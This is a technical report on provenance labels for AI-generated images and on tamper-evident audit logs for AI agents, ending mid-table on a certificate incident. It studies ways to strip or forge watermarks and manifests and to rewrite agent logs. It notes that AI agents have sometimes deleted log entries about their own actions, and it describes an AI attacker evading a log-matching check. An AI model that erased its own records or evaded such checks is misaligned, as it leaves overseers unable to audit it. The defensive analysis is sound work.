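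Photographers who publish under their own names have little to lose if readers can link their pictures. For them, a separate key for the camera, weekly certificates and timestamps from an outside authority would be a sensible combination that needs no new kind of sensor. Someone who photographs police violence anonymously may be in danger if readers can link the pictures, so Apple's approach suits them better if they are willing to trust Apple.

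## Removing, copying and contradicting provenance labels

Someone who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph can usually just take a screenshot of it, because the new file has no manifest. This doesn't require a hacked phone or a stolen key. Honest users often remove manifests by accident too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip them.

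### What platforms do with the data

Indicator, a publication that studies online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but Indicator reported in October 2025 that they had correctly labelled only 169 of the posts (33%). Its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026 and used more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

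These audits counted visible labels, so they don't show how often a platform deleted a manifest. Labels can also fail to appear because companies don't all use the same fields, as explained in *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) by IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata format. LinkedIn doesn't seem to read the ordinary metadata where Meta's generator puts its AI disclosure, and Instagram doesn't seem to read the C2PA manifests that OpenAI and Google use. Pinterest reads both kinds, but it recognised only OpenAI's manifests because Google's follow a different version of the standard.

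A platform may also read a manifest without telling its users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms use the data internally. Young and colleagues shared one signed AI image on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the image's credentials automatically, but in their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the uploader chose to add one, which a forger wouldn't do.

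### Why a missing manifest proves nothing

Suppose 1,000 pictures of a flood are circulating, 900 real and 100 AI-generated. Few cameras sign their pictures and most uploads lose the manifest, so only 20 of the real pictures and 30 of the AI-generated ones still have one. Of the 950 pictures without a manifest, 70 are AI-generated, or about 7%, compared with 10% of all the pictures. In this example, a picture without a manifest is therefore slightly less likely to be AI-generated than one picked at random from the full set.

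The inference would be stronger if genuine files normally kept their manifests. If 850 of the real pictures had one, 70 of the 120 pictures without one would be AI-generated. But a reader who rejected all 120 would also reject 50 real pictures. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of media without provenance data as such data becomes more common, and they worry about how this would affect people who record human rights abuses without access to the right tools.

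### Watermarks

Provenance services use watermarks and fingerprints to find a lost manifest again. C2PA calls both of them soft bindings. A watermark is a pattern of small changes to the pixels or sound, too faint for people to notice, that encodes a short string of bits. Simmons and Winograd (2024), in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media*, describe how a broadcaster could use one. Adapted to the flood photograph, their method works like this:

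1. The newspaper embeds a watermark that contains the address of the manifest. It then signs the manifest and keeps a copy in an online store.
2. A reader's program decodes the watermark in a copy that has lost its manifest, and requests the manifest from the store.
3. The program checks the signature on the manifest, and whether the signer is on its list of trusted publishers.
4. It hashes the copy and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

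Simmons and Winograd assume that anyone can alter or remove a watermark, so the program trusts only the signed manifest that the watermark leads to.

Nobody has settled who should run these stores. A publisher or AI company can run its own, and Young and colleagues leave open whether a shared collection should be central or decentralised. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design that uses a distributed ledger to link each watermark's identifier to the manifest's address.

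In the best recent comparison of these methods, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested image watermarks on 85 pictures. Every watermark that qualified for their ranking survived ordinary compression, resizing, blurring and brightness changes, but cropping was much harder to survive. When a crop halved an image's width and height, the decoder for TrustMark, an open-source watermark, got about half the bits right, which is no better than guessing. Meta's Pixel Seal got 83% right, and a method designed to find marks in small areas got 96%.

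Recovering most of a watermark's bits may not be enough to find a manifest. At the setting that Kazempourradi and colleagues ranked highest, 98.8% of Pixel Seal's bits were correct after typical JPEG compression, but all 256 were correct in only 32% of images. TrustMark, which includes error correction, recovered the exact identifier every time at its default strength.

Error correction can also turn random bits into a valid code. TrustMark's four versions reported a watermark on 5.9% to 15.3% of the unmarked images. These rates count an image if the decoder reported a watermark on any of four copies (one untouched, the others compressed, shrunk or cropped). Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checkers to test for the particular code they expect, rather than accept any valid code. If a checker requires at least 74 of TrustMark's 100 bits to match that code, random bits should pass less than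 once in a million tries.

That advice suits a newspaper checking for its own watermark better than a reader who finds an unfamiliar picture and doesn't know which code to expect. The reader's program would have to try every code in the store, and with a million codes, a one-in-a-million error rate per code gives little protection against false matches. Even so, a false TrustMark detection would seldom lead to the wrong manifest, because TrustMark's identifiers have 61 bits and a random one would almost never belong to a real entry. False detections are more dangerous with a tool that reports "AI-generated" as soon as it detects any watermark.

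### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short value computed from a picture, designed so that similar pictures have similar values. Computing it doesn't change the picture. A registry stores the fingerprints of known pictures with links to their manifests, and a reader's program searches it for the closest match. Fingerprinting also works for old archives that nobody watermarked.

One of the simplest fingerprints divides a picture into blocks and writes a 1 for each block that is brighter than average and a 0 for each that is darker. Here it is with four blocks:

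| Picture | Brightness of the blocks | Average | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood photograph | 200, 40, 180, 60 | 120 | 1010 |
| The same photograph, recompressed | 196, 46, 175, 63 | 120 | 1010 |
| An unrelated picture | 230, 90, 150, 50 | 130 | 1010 |

The fingerprint survives recompression, but it also matches the unrelated picture. Real fingerprints are much longer, so such collisions are rarer, but each search of a large registry makes many comparisons. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their main threshold at one false match per ten million comparisons. With their registry of 98,985 images, that means about one false match per hundred searches for unregistered pictures. With 100 million images, there would be about ten false matches per search.

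At that threshold, the best fingerprint that a commercial service could freely use found 65.0% of altered copies. Methods trained on data restricted to non-commercial use found up to 75.5%. The researchers also tested watermarks and fingerprints together on the same altered copies, and at least one of the two succeeded for 69% of images. Nearly a third of the copies would have stayed unlinked, even though the test included no deliberate attempts to break the link.

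Watermarking and fingerprinting can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their originals. ISCC is the only open standard among the nine fingerprints on C2PA's list. A registry that uses both methods should probably store the fingerprint of the watermarked version.

### Deliberate removal and forgery

Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it removes pixel-level watermarks. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to defeat even the best watermarks, citing a winning competition entry that removed nearly all of them with little loss of image quality. A public detector makes removal easier, because an attacker can keep submitting slightly different versions of an image until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

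An attacker might also copy a watermark from a genuine photograph to a false one, so that the false one leads to the genuine photograph's manifest. *Soft Redaction* describes a defence in which the signed manifest also contains the original picture's fingerprint, and the program rejects the match if the fingerprint of the picture being checked is too different. But attackers can forge fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that made unrelated images match a chosen target under PhotoDNA and PDQ, two widely used fingerprinting systems. They also cite attacks that reconstructed recognisable pictures from their fingerprints, so publishing a fingerprint in a manifest can reveal a picture that the owner wanted to keep private. *Soft Redaction* proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the checker learn that two fingerprints are close without seeing the original one.

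Soft bindings therefore help against an editor who only deletes the manifest, but much less against one who also attacks the watermark. They do nothing against an intruder or a rogue signer who watermarks and registers a false picture. A dishonest store operator can make a manifest impossible to find and, by colluding with a trusted signer, can replace it with a false one.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term reversal attack for making real content look synthetic, or synthetic content look real. Suppose an official wants to discredit the flood photograph:

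1. The official opens the real photograph in an AI editing tool and uses it to remove a leaf from the water.
2. The tool adds its watermark and signs a manifest, which correctly states that AI changed part of the picture.
3. The official posts the result. A checker that reads only the watermark reports that the picture is AI-generated.

Every signature here is genuine, and the official never needed a key. The best remedy is for the checker to show the original photograph and mark the area that changed, so that a reader can see the edit was trivial.

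An attacker can make an AI-generated picture look real by removing its manifest and watermark, then signing it as a photograph with a stolen camera certificate. Changing the date in a picture's unsigned metadata is much easier. Golaszewski and colleagues changed a location this way.

### When Microsoft would trust a result

To limit such attacks, Young and colleagues call a result "high-confidence" in only two cases. Either the file still has a manifest from a trusted signer and the hash in it matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. They never count a fingerprint match as high-confidence.

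They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint, for media that a company generates and signs in its own secure cloud. Only 20 give high confidence. In 16 of these, a valid manifest is still attached. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match the file, but the watermark still allows high confidence. These are counts of possible cases and don't show how often each would happen.

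A watermark can reliably recover a manifest that a platform has deleted only if the picture data is unchanged, because the hash must still match. After a screenshot or recompression, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches, so Young and colleagues rate the result as low-confidence. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators.

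This is cautious, but it would leave readers with no answer for many of the copies they see. Simmons and Winograd make a more useful suggestion for news: when the hash doesn't match, the platform can use the signed manifest to fetch the publisher's original and show it beside the copy. A reader can then judge whether somebody recompressed the flood photograph or added a body to it. The publisher has to keep the original available, which is easier for a newspaper than for a person with a phone.

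### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A signed manifest and a watermark can each pass their own check and still contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed how easily this happens:

1. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open AI model, and kept an unmarked set for comparison.
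2. They added a Pixel Seal watermark to each image, and counted it as detected if at least about 75% of its 256 bits were correct.
3. They signed one set of watermarked images with an honest manifest, which stated that an AI model had created them.
4. They signed another set with a misleading manifest, which listed only an edit in a photo editor and didn't mention AI.
5. They made three more sets by compressing, cropping or simulating a screenshot of the watermarked images, then signed these with the misleading manifest too.

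A further set with a watermark but no manifest brought the total to seven sets and 3,500 test files. The watermark survived in every marked file. Even after cropping, the worst image matched 90.2% of the watermark's bits, while unmarked images averaged 50.2%. The public Content Credentials Verify tool labelled an image with the honest manifest as AI-generated and the same image with the misleading manifest as edited by a person. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

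The researchers then applied a simple rule that compares the two signals, and it sorted all 3,500 files correctly. This perfect score is limited evidence, because they had chosen both signals, knew which watermark to look for, used the same 500 pictures throughout and tested no real photographs. The more important finding is that the watermark survived ordinary editing, but the public tool did not take it into account.

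Nemecek and colleagues say the C2PA standard permits the misleading manifest because it doesn't require signers to disclose the use of AI. Their example may still violate the standard, since version 2.3 requires a manifest to state whether the program created the picture or opened an existing one, and their manifest seems to list only an edit. But a forger could comply by truthfully stating that the editor opened an existing file.

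The same gap appears in Microsoft's procedure. Young and colleagues write that the watermark doesn't need to be checked once an attached manifest is valid and its hash matches. A checker that followed this advice would accept the misleading files if they came from a trusted signer. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations, and say the list isn't exhaustive, but none pairs a matching manifest with a watermark that leads to a different file's manifest.

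| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | What a checker may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing about where the file came from |
| No | Yes | An AI tool probably made or edited at least part of it, unless the detection is false or somebody copied the watermark. The checker should look for the lost manifest |
| Yes | No | The signer made these statements, and nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since. AI may still have made it |
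| Yes | Yes | If the manifest discloses AI, the two signals support each other. If it doesn't, one of them is false or incomplete, and a person should investigate |

Nemecek and colleagues call a file an "authenticated fake" if it has an AI watermark but its manifest doesn't disclose AI use. The name is accurate only if the watermark is right. The same contradiction would arise if somebody copied an AI watermark onto a real photograph without breaking its signature, for example by adding the watermark before a compromised camera signed the picture. An honest editor could also cause it by opening an AI picture that had already lost its manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) more cautiously treats disagreement between the watermark and the manifest as a reason for a reviewer to investigate.

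Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared the two signals. Some tools now at least read both. OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows a checker that returns separate results for C2PA and for SynthID, Google's watermark, which OpenAI has adopted. In the example shown, the checker finds a trusted manifest but no watermark. The checker looks only for signs of OpenAI's own tools, so it wouldn't resolve a contradiction between another company's watermark and a newspaper's manifest.

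### Whether more signals help

The case for layering signals is that they fail in different circumstances. OpenAI explains that a manifest can carry detailed context, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests also support layering, since watermarks and fingerprints often failed on different copies. With layering, an attacker who wants to hide a picture's origin has to defeat every signal.

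An attacker who only wants to cause doubt has an easier job, because corrupting one signal is enough. Every extra detector also adds mistakes. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of real photographs, almost 10% of those photographs would be flagged by at least one detector. Young and colleagues, who support layering, note that adding several watermarks to a file over its lifetime makes detection less accurate.

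Today's detectors aren't reliable enough for one detector's result to override another's. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one company had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) notes that Reuters found Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped, and that SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen.

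Layering is still useful if checkers use the signals for different purposes. They can use a watermark or fingerprint to find a signed manifest, then verify the manifest's signature. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that editing programs check for existing watermarks before signing, which would catch some contradictions before publication. But each program would need access to every major company's detector, and a program that did not sign after a false alarm would leave an honest photographer without a manifest. Signing the picture and recording the detection in the manifest would be safer, because later readers could then question the detection.

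## Logs of what AI agents do

When the firm's AI agent pays a supplier, the auditor has only records to examine, whereas a reader who doubts a photograph's label can at least look at the photograph. The most detailed record usually comes from the agent's own software.

That software, often called a harness, passes messages between the language model and its tools, and writes the log as it goes. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Careful reading is a poor substitute for such a check. When the researchers altered one passage in each of 115 records, the best AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

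An AI agent often has permission to change files, and its own log may be one of them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular open-source agents, mostly with their recommended settings. On three of them, an attacker who could only send the agent messages tampered with the log files. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) notes that AI agents have sometimes deleted log entries about their own actions.

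An accurate log can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an entry that records a database call but leaves out the query and the result. Likewise, an auditor can't compare "paid a supplier" with a bank statement if the entry lacks the amount and the account number.

### Where one payment leaves a record

Suppose the agent pays the printer €4,800. At least seven places could hold a record of it.

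| Place | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's servers | The request to the model and the model's reply, including the proposed payment | Whether the agent's software carried out the payment |
| The agent's software | The whole sequence of steps | Anything the software leaves out or invents |
| The firm's approval server | The manager's approval of this amount and account | Whether the payment followed |
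| The firm's gateway, which forwards the agent's requests | The request as it left the firm | Requests that take another route |
| The machine's kernel | The programs that ran and the connections they opened | The contents of an encrypted request |
| The bank | The request it received and the money it moved | Why the agent made the payment |
| The printer's accounts | The money that arrived, and for which invoice | The agent's part in it |

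The model provider's copy is useful if the firm might rewrite its own records. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the team's own outside ledger. But the provider stores only what the agent's software sends it. In another experiment, they made the software change a failed test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The record of model traffic then contained the false result. A separate record of the processes on the machine exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

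The same could happen with a payment. If the bank refused to pay the printer but the software reported to the model that the payment had gone through, the provider's copy would match the false log, and the auditor would need the bank's records to detect the error.

### Four possible signers

A signature's independence depends on who makes it, and the simplest choice of signer is the agent's own process. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software around the model carries out each tool call and authenticates a receipt with a key that the model can't access. This catches a model that reports a payment it never made, but it doesn't catch a dishonest operator, because the operator controls the software.

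The firm could move the job to its gateway. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for agent gateways that keeps a hash-chained log with authentication tags and periodic anchors. The log can expose changes by someone with access to some of the machine's files, but the paper's threat model excludes an attacker who takes over the whole machine. A gateway on a separate machine from the agent would be safer from an intruder who controls the agent, but the firm could still make the gateway sign anything.

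Isolated parts of the machine can sign instead. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes observers that keep their keys in a trusted execution environment and record model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to the agent's memory, and delegated tasks. In Figuera's alternative, Right to History, a small kernel on the owner's hardware logs the agent's actions. Customers who rent a hosted agent can't use this approach because they don't control the hardware.

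Finally, the service that receives the request can sign a record of it. For the payment, this is the bank.

The table assumes the company running the agent also runs the log, except in the last row, where the log is public and has witnesses. "Yes" means the attacker can't alter or forge the signed records undetected.

| Signer | Editor | Intruder on the agent's machine | Dishonest operator | Rogue signer | Colluding parties |
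|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Yes, without the key | No | No | No | No |
| A gateway run by the same company | Yes, without the key | Yes, if the gateway is on a separate machine | No | No | No |
| An isolated kernel or secure hardware | Yes | Yes, while the isolation holds | Partly, because whoever owns the machine may be able to extract the key | No | No |
| The receiving service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the service joins them |

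None of the four withstands the rogue signer, because even an honest bank will sign an accurate record of a payment approved with the manager's stolen key.

The bank is the best party to sign a record of what happened to the money, but it doesn't know which invoice the agent read or which rule allowed the payment. An auditor who needs those details has to use the firm's own log, but can at least check the payment recorded there against the bank's record.

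### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents the most thorough recent design for the firm's own log. The recorder intercepts each tool call and logs the action the model proposed, the rules that allowed or blocked it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, which documents the agent had read, which software versions it used, and which other agent requested the action.

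The recorder links the entries in a hash chain. It also groups them into batches, called epochs, and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then computes

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>),

where M<sub>t</sub> is the root of batch t and R<sub>t−1</sub> is the value for the previous batch. It publishes R<sub>t</sub> on a blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next value no longer fits. The contents of the entries stay off the blockchain in encrypted form, each with its own key, so the firm can show an auditor three entries without revealing the other 97.

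The adversary takes over the agent's machine, then edits, deletes or reorders entries, or shows different histories to different readers. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The hash chain alone caught 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Adding Merkle batches raised this to 100%. Only the version with published roots detected conflicting histories, and it detected all of them.

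These perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the tests of the chain seem to use an attacker who changes an entry without recomputing the later hashes. A competent intruder would recompute them, and the published roots protect against that.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to seal the batch and sign a blockchain transaction. The structured entries made investigations easier. In a simulated attack, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was right, while a search by field returned only the right one.

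### How much an intruder can still rewrite

An intruder can rewrite everything the recorder has logged since the last published root. If the recorder publishes a root every T minutes and the blockchain takes d minutes to confirm it, an intruder who arrives at a random moment can rewrite T/2 + d minutes of history on average, and at most T + d.

The table uses a confirmation time of one minute. It bases costs on the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed for a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, about $0.0023 per root.

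| Interval between roots | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes | $1,206 |
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 minutes | $121 |
| 1 hour | 31 minutes | 61 minutes | $20 |

On Ethereum itself, even hourly roots would cost about $60,000 a year.

The prototype closes a batch after a fixed number of events. A batch of 100 fills in 100 seconds at one event per second, but would take five hours to fill for a payment agent that logs 20 events an hour. This firm should therefore close batches at fixed time intervals.

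Even a short window is a problem, because it includes the entries that show how the intruder got in. Adding forward integrity would protect those entries from an intruder, but not from the firm. A dishonest firm could also delay publishing a root until it had edited the batch, so an outsider has to check that the roots appear on time.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that they do not aim for a complete log and that actions can bypass the recorder. They suggest running the gateway in attested hardware in future, which would make a bypass harder.

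### Sello: a receipt from the other side

Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the receiving service write the record. It is meant for an owner who doesn't trust the company that hosts the agent. Suppose the firm rents its payment agent from such a company:

1. The firm gives the agent an authorization token that contains the firm's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it.
2. The agent sends the token to the bank with the payment request.
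3. The bank checks the token's signature, then makes or refuses the payment.
4. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the firm's key, signs the result with its own key, and submits it to a public log with witnesses. The log returns an inclusion proof.
6. Later, the firm hashes its token and searches the log for receipts labelled with that hash. It checks each receipt's signature and inclusion proof, then decrypts it.

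The formula for a receipt is

receipt = COSE_Sign1(HPKE.Seal<sub>pk_owner</sub>(body), sk_service).

Here HPKE.Seal encrypts the body with the owner's public key, and COSE_Sign1 signs the encrypted body with the service's private key. Both are standard methods. The hosting company can't substitute its own encryption key, because that would invalidate the issuer's signature on the token.

Someone who steals the bank's signing key can forge receipts until the bank revokes the key. Sello uses the time the log added a receipt, not the date inside it, to decide whether the receipt came before the revocation, so the thief can't get around the revocation by backdating a forgery.

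Creating a receipt took the service about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took the owner about 0.28. A receipt is 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the request. These timings exclude sending the receipt to a real log, which the service can do after answering the agent.

Receipts stay small because they hold only hashes of the request and response. If the hosting company deletes or changes the original request, the basic receipt proves that the bank received something different from what the altered log shows, but it doesn't give the firm the true amount. For payments, the bank should therefore add the amount in an optional field.

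Figuera is candid about three larger gaps:

- **Actions that call no service.** If the agent deletes a file on its own machine, nobody else is there to sign a receipt. Services could send regular signals so that a missing one would reveal suppression, but the hosting company could block those too, and Sello doesn't yet include them.
- **Colluding services.** If the bank helps the hosting company, it can sign a false receipt. When an action involves several services, an honest one may contradict it.
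- **No reason to take part.** In May 2026, no services issued Sello receipts. Figuera hopes that regulation, payment systems that require receipts, or customers willing to pay for them might change this.

Payments may be the easiest place to start, since banks already keep records and send statements. It is harder to see why a website would sign a receipt for every page an agent reads.

Sello also protects the owner better than it protects an auditor who distrusts the owner. The firm could give the auditor one token and hide another, and the auditor wouldn't know which of the bank's other encrypted receipts belonged to the firm. The auditor would need a list of the firm's tokens from their issuer. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well, which would help once the regulator had found the receipt.

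### Genuine receipts and complete sets

A valid receipt proves that the bank signed it, but not that the firm has all the bank's receipts. Figuera points out that if a log's operator returns ten receipts and withholds another ten, the first ten pass every check. The firm can avoid relying on the operator's search by downloading the whole log, or it can ask services to use several logs. The operator could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, which a withheld receipt would later prove false.

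This makes it much easier to refute a claim about an agent than to support one. Suppose the firm claims that the manager approved every payment in March. Zhao shows that a single payment with no logged approval refutes this if the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved payment. If the firm has lost part of the approval log, a missing approval may have been in that part, so its absence doesn't prove a violation, and the auditor should report that the question can't be decided.

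Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions. If the bank numbers the agent's payments and the auditor receives numbers 1, 2 and 4, payment 3 is missing. *HANSARD* uses a separate counter for each channel it observes. A counter can't reveal a payment made through a different bank, and the auditor may not notice if the last number is missing. An intruder who controls the counter can also hide a payment by not numbering it.

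Theodoro tested a counter by deleting records from real agent sessions and then estimating the original number of actions, allowing for missing numbers at the end. The counter's range should have contained the true total about 95% of the time.

| How the records went missing | Range contained the true total |
|---|---|
| One at a time, independently | 94.4% |
| At a rate that all of a session's logs shared | 48.0% |
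| In blocks of 12 actions | 0% |
| 5% of actions bypassed the gateway and got no number | 0.2% |

Comparing totals with a second record is also only a partial check. Suppose the firm's log and the bank's both list four payments that add up to €5,895, but the fourth is €900 to the printer in the firm's log and €900 to the intruder in the bank's. The totals match even though the recipients differ, so the auditor has to match each payment by amount, account and, preferably, a shared reference number.

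The matching has to go both ways, because the firm may have omitted an entry that appears only in the bank's log or invented one that appears only in its own. Dai and colleagues tested this method on agents' messages, using rules fixed in advance. It found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented messages raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An AI attacker that knew the rules then got 35 false messages through by repeating genuine ones. Letting each outside entry match only one entry in the agent's record stopped all 50 of its next attempts. A payment auditor needs the same rule, or the firm could use one bank entry to justify two invoices.

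A log can disagree with outside records even when nobody has tampered with either. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a system that records its decision on each tool call before it answers the agent. Shaw crashed, froze or slowed parts of the system during 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached the agent's side was in the log, but 287 logged decisions never arrived and 4,548 arrived too late to use. A logged approval with no matching bank payment may therefore mean only that the agent never received the answer. When Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but all the hash chains still verified.

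An auditor can compare two incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose one log has 80 payments, another has 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 60% of the payments in the first, so its 60 payments are probably about 60% of all payments, which puts the total at about 100. The logs contain 92 different payments between them, so about eight are missing from both.

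This estimate assumes that the two logs miss payments independently. Theodoro tested a version of it by repeatedly shutting down parts of a live logging system. The estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and if those count as failures, there are too few successes to establish Theodoro's target of 90%. The method also needed a record of the final state, such as which files had changed. With only the two activity logs, which lost entries in the same outages, it succeeded in 10 of the 277 runs.

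The firm's bank balance is a similar record of the final state. If the balance falls by €5,895 and the listed payments add up to €4,995, €900 is unaccounted for, though a later refund could hide this. Statistical estimates work better for accidents than for attacks. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state, and the success rate fell to 18.7% with no warning in the result. An intruder chooses which entries to delete, so the bias could be much worse.

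### Which model made the decision

The log may also name the AI model that proposed the payment. The firm usually has only the provider's word for this, because all it sees is the text it sends and the text it gets back. A provider could save money by using a smaller model or a compressed version of the advertised one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original model's. This doesn't prove that the services meant to deceive anyone, but their customers weren't getting quite what the name implied.

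A customer can test whether a service is running the model it claims to, without the provider's help, by asking many short questions and comparing the pattern of answers with the genuine model's. These tests can miss substitutions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier almost perfectly distinguished a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from compressed versions, but did no better than guessing with an 8-billion-parameter model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many stronger methods need access that hosted services don't give.

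Testing a service today also can't show which model it used in March. The provider has to create that evidence when it answers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can prove that a particular model produced the answer without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that define it. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a version that proves the calculation layer by layer. It lets an auditor detect a substituted model or a changed prompt, but the provider still sees the prompt. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead of general proofs of this kind at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation, which is far too much for routine use.

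The same paper proposes a method with lower overhead. With each answer, the provider commits to a sample of the model's internal activity, much as a log operator commits to a root. An auditor can later ask to see the sample and test whether it fits the advertised model. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the computation and 224 bytes to each request. The provider has to commit when it answers because, if it only had to produce the sample on request, it could answer customers with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only for auditors.

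These methods address a dishonest provider. The commitment gives statistical evidence, while the zero-knowledge proof relies on cryptography. Attested hardware could also be used, but it has the weaknesses described earlier. None of them stops an intruder in the firm's own software from changing the model's answer before acting on it. For the €4,800 payment, the firm should probably focus on the bank's records first, since where the money went matters more than which model was used.

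### Standards for agents' records

Several groups are writing standards, but most are still drafts. The closest to an official internet standard for agents is the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which an IETF working group published as a draft in September 2026. Zhao reports that it requires tamper-evident audit records, but that its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still lack the details needed to match it against a bank statement. Under AIMS, a confirmation in the agent's own interface also isn't authorization by itself and must be tied to a permission from a separate server.

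A second IETF effort, AUDIT, had held an exploratory session but wasn't yet a working group when Shaw described it in November. Individual authors have submitted competing drafts. One requires a record before any high-risk action and adds signed statements that the records are complete. The statements would make a company accountable if they were false, but wouldn't ensure that the records are complete. According to another draft, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

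Receipts have no agreed format either. Figuera compared Sello with seven other projects, including two individual IETF drafts in which a proxy or gateway on the agent's side signs the receipts, and concluded that only Sello has the receiving service sign. That seems unfair to Signet, because Figuera also writes that Signet's receiving server signs a response with its own key. The IETF group behind the supply-chain standard by Birkholz and colleagues had no draft for agents' tool calls in May.

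Two broader standards are further along. According to Zhao, at the end of September the international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

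## Monitoring a log and refusing what is not in it

A log can restrain people in two ways. Somebody can read it and act on what they find, as when a manager checks every week for approvals they never gave. Or software can refuse anything without proof that it was logged, as when a bank releases a payment only if the approval is in the log.

Monitoring the log depends on refusing approvals that are not in it, and vice versa. A thief with the manager's key would keep a forged approval out of the log if the bank paid without proof that it was logged, and could safely log it if nobody read the log.

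### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, at 1.1.1.1, finds the numerical address behind a website's name. Devices that encrypt these lookups first check the server's certificate for 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission.

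Fina said that its staff had entered the address by mistake while testing their system, and that they had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this, but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a private key, a way to intercept the victim's traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android didn't.

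The certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs itself and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to unexpected certificates. It still missed these, for three reasons:

1. Its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses.
2. It had too little filtering, and so many legitimate certificates that its staff couldn't keep up with manual reviews.
3. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its own domains.

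Outsiders noticed the certificates first, and one of them posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received two private reports and misjudged both. Its staff did not react until 3 September, when they saw a report on a public mailing list. The same day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) gave details of three certificates that were still valid.

| From | To | Time |
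|---|---|---|
| The first certificate | The first public report | More than 18 months |
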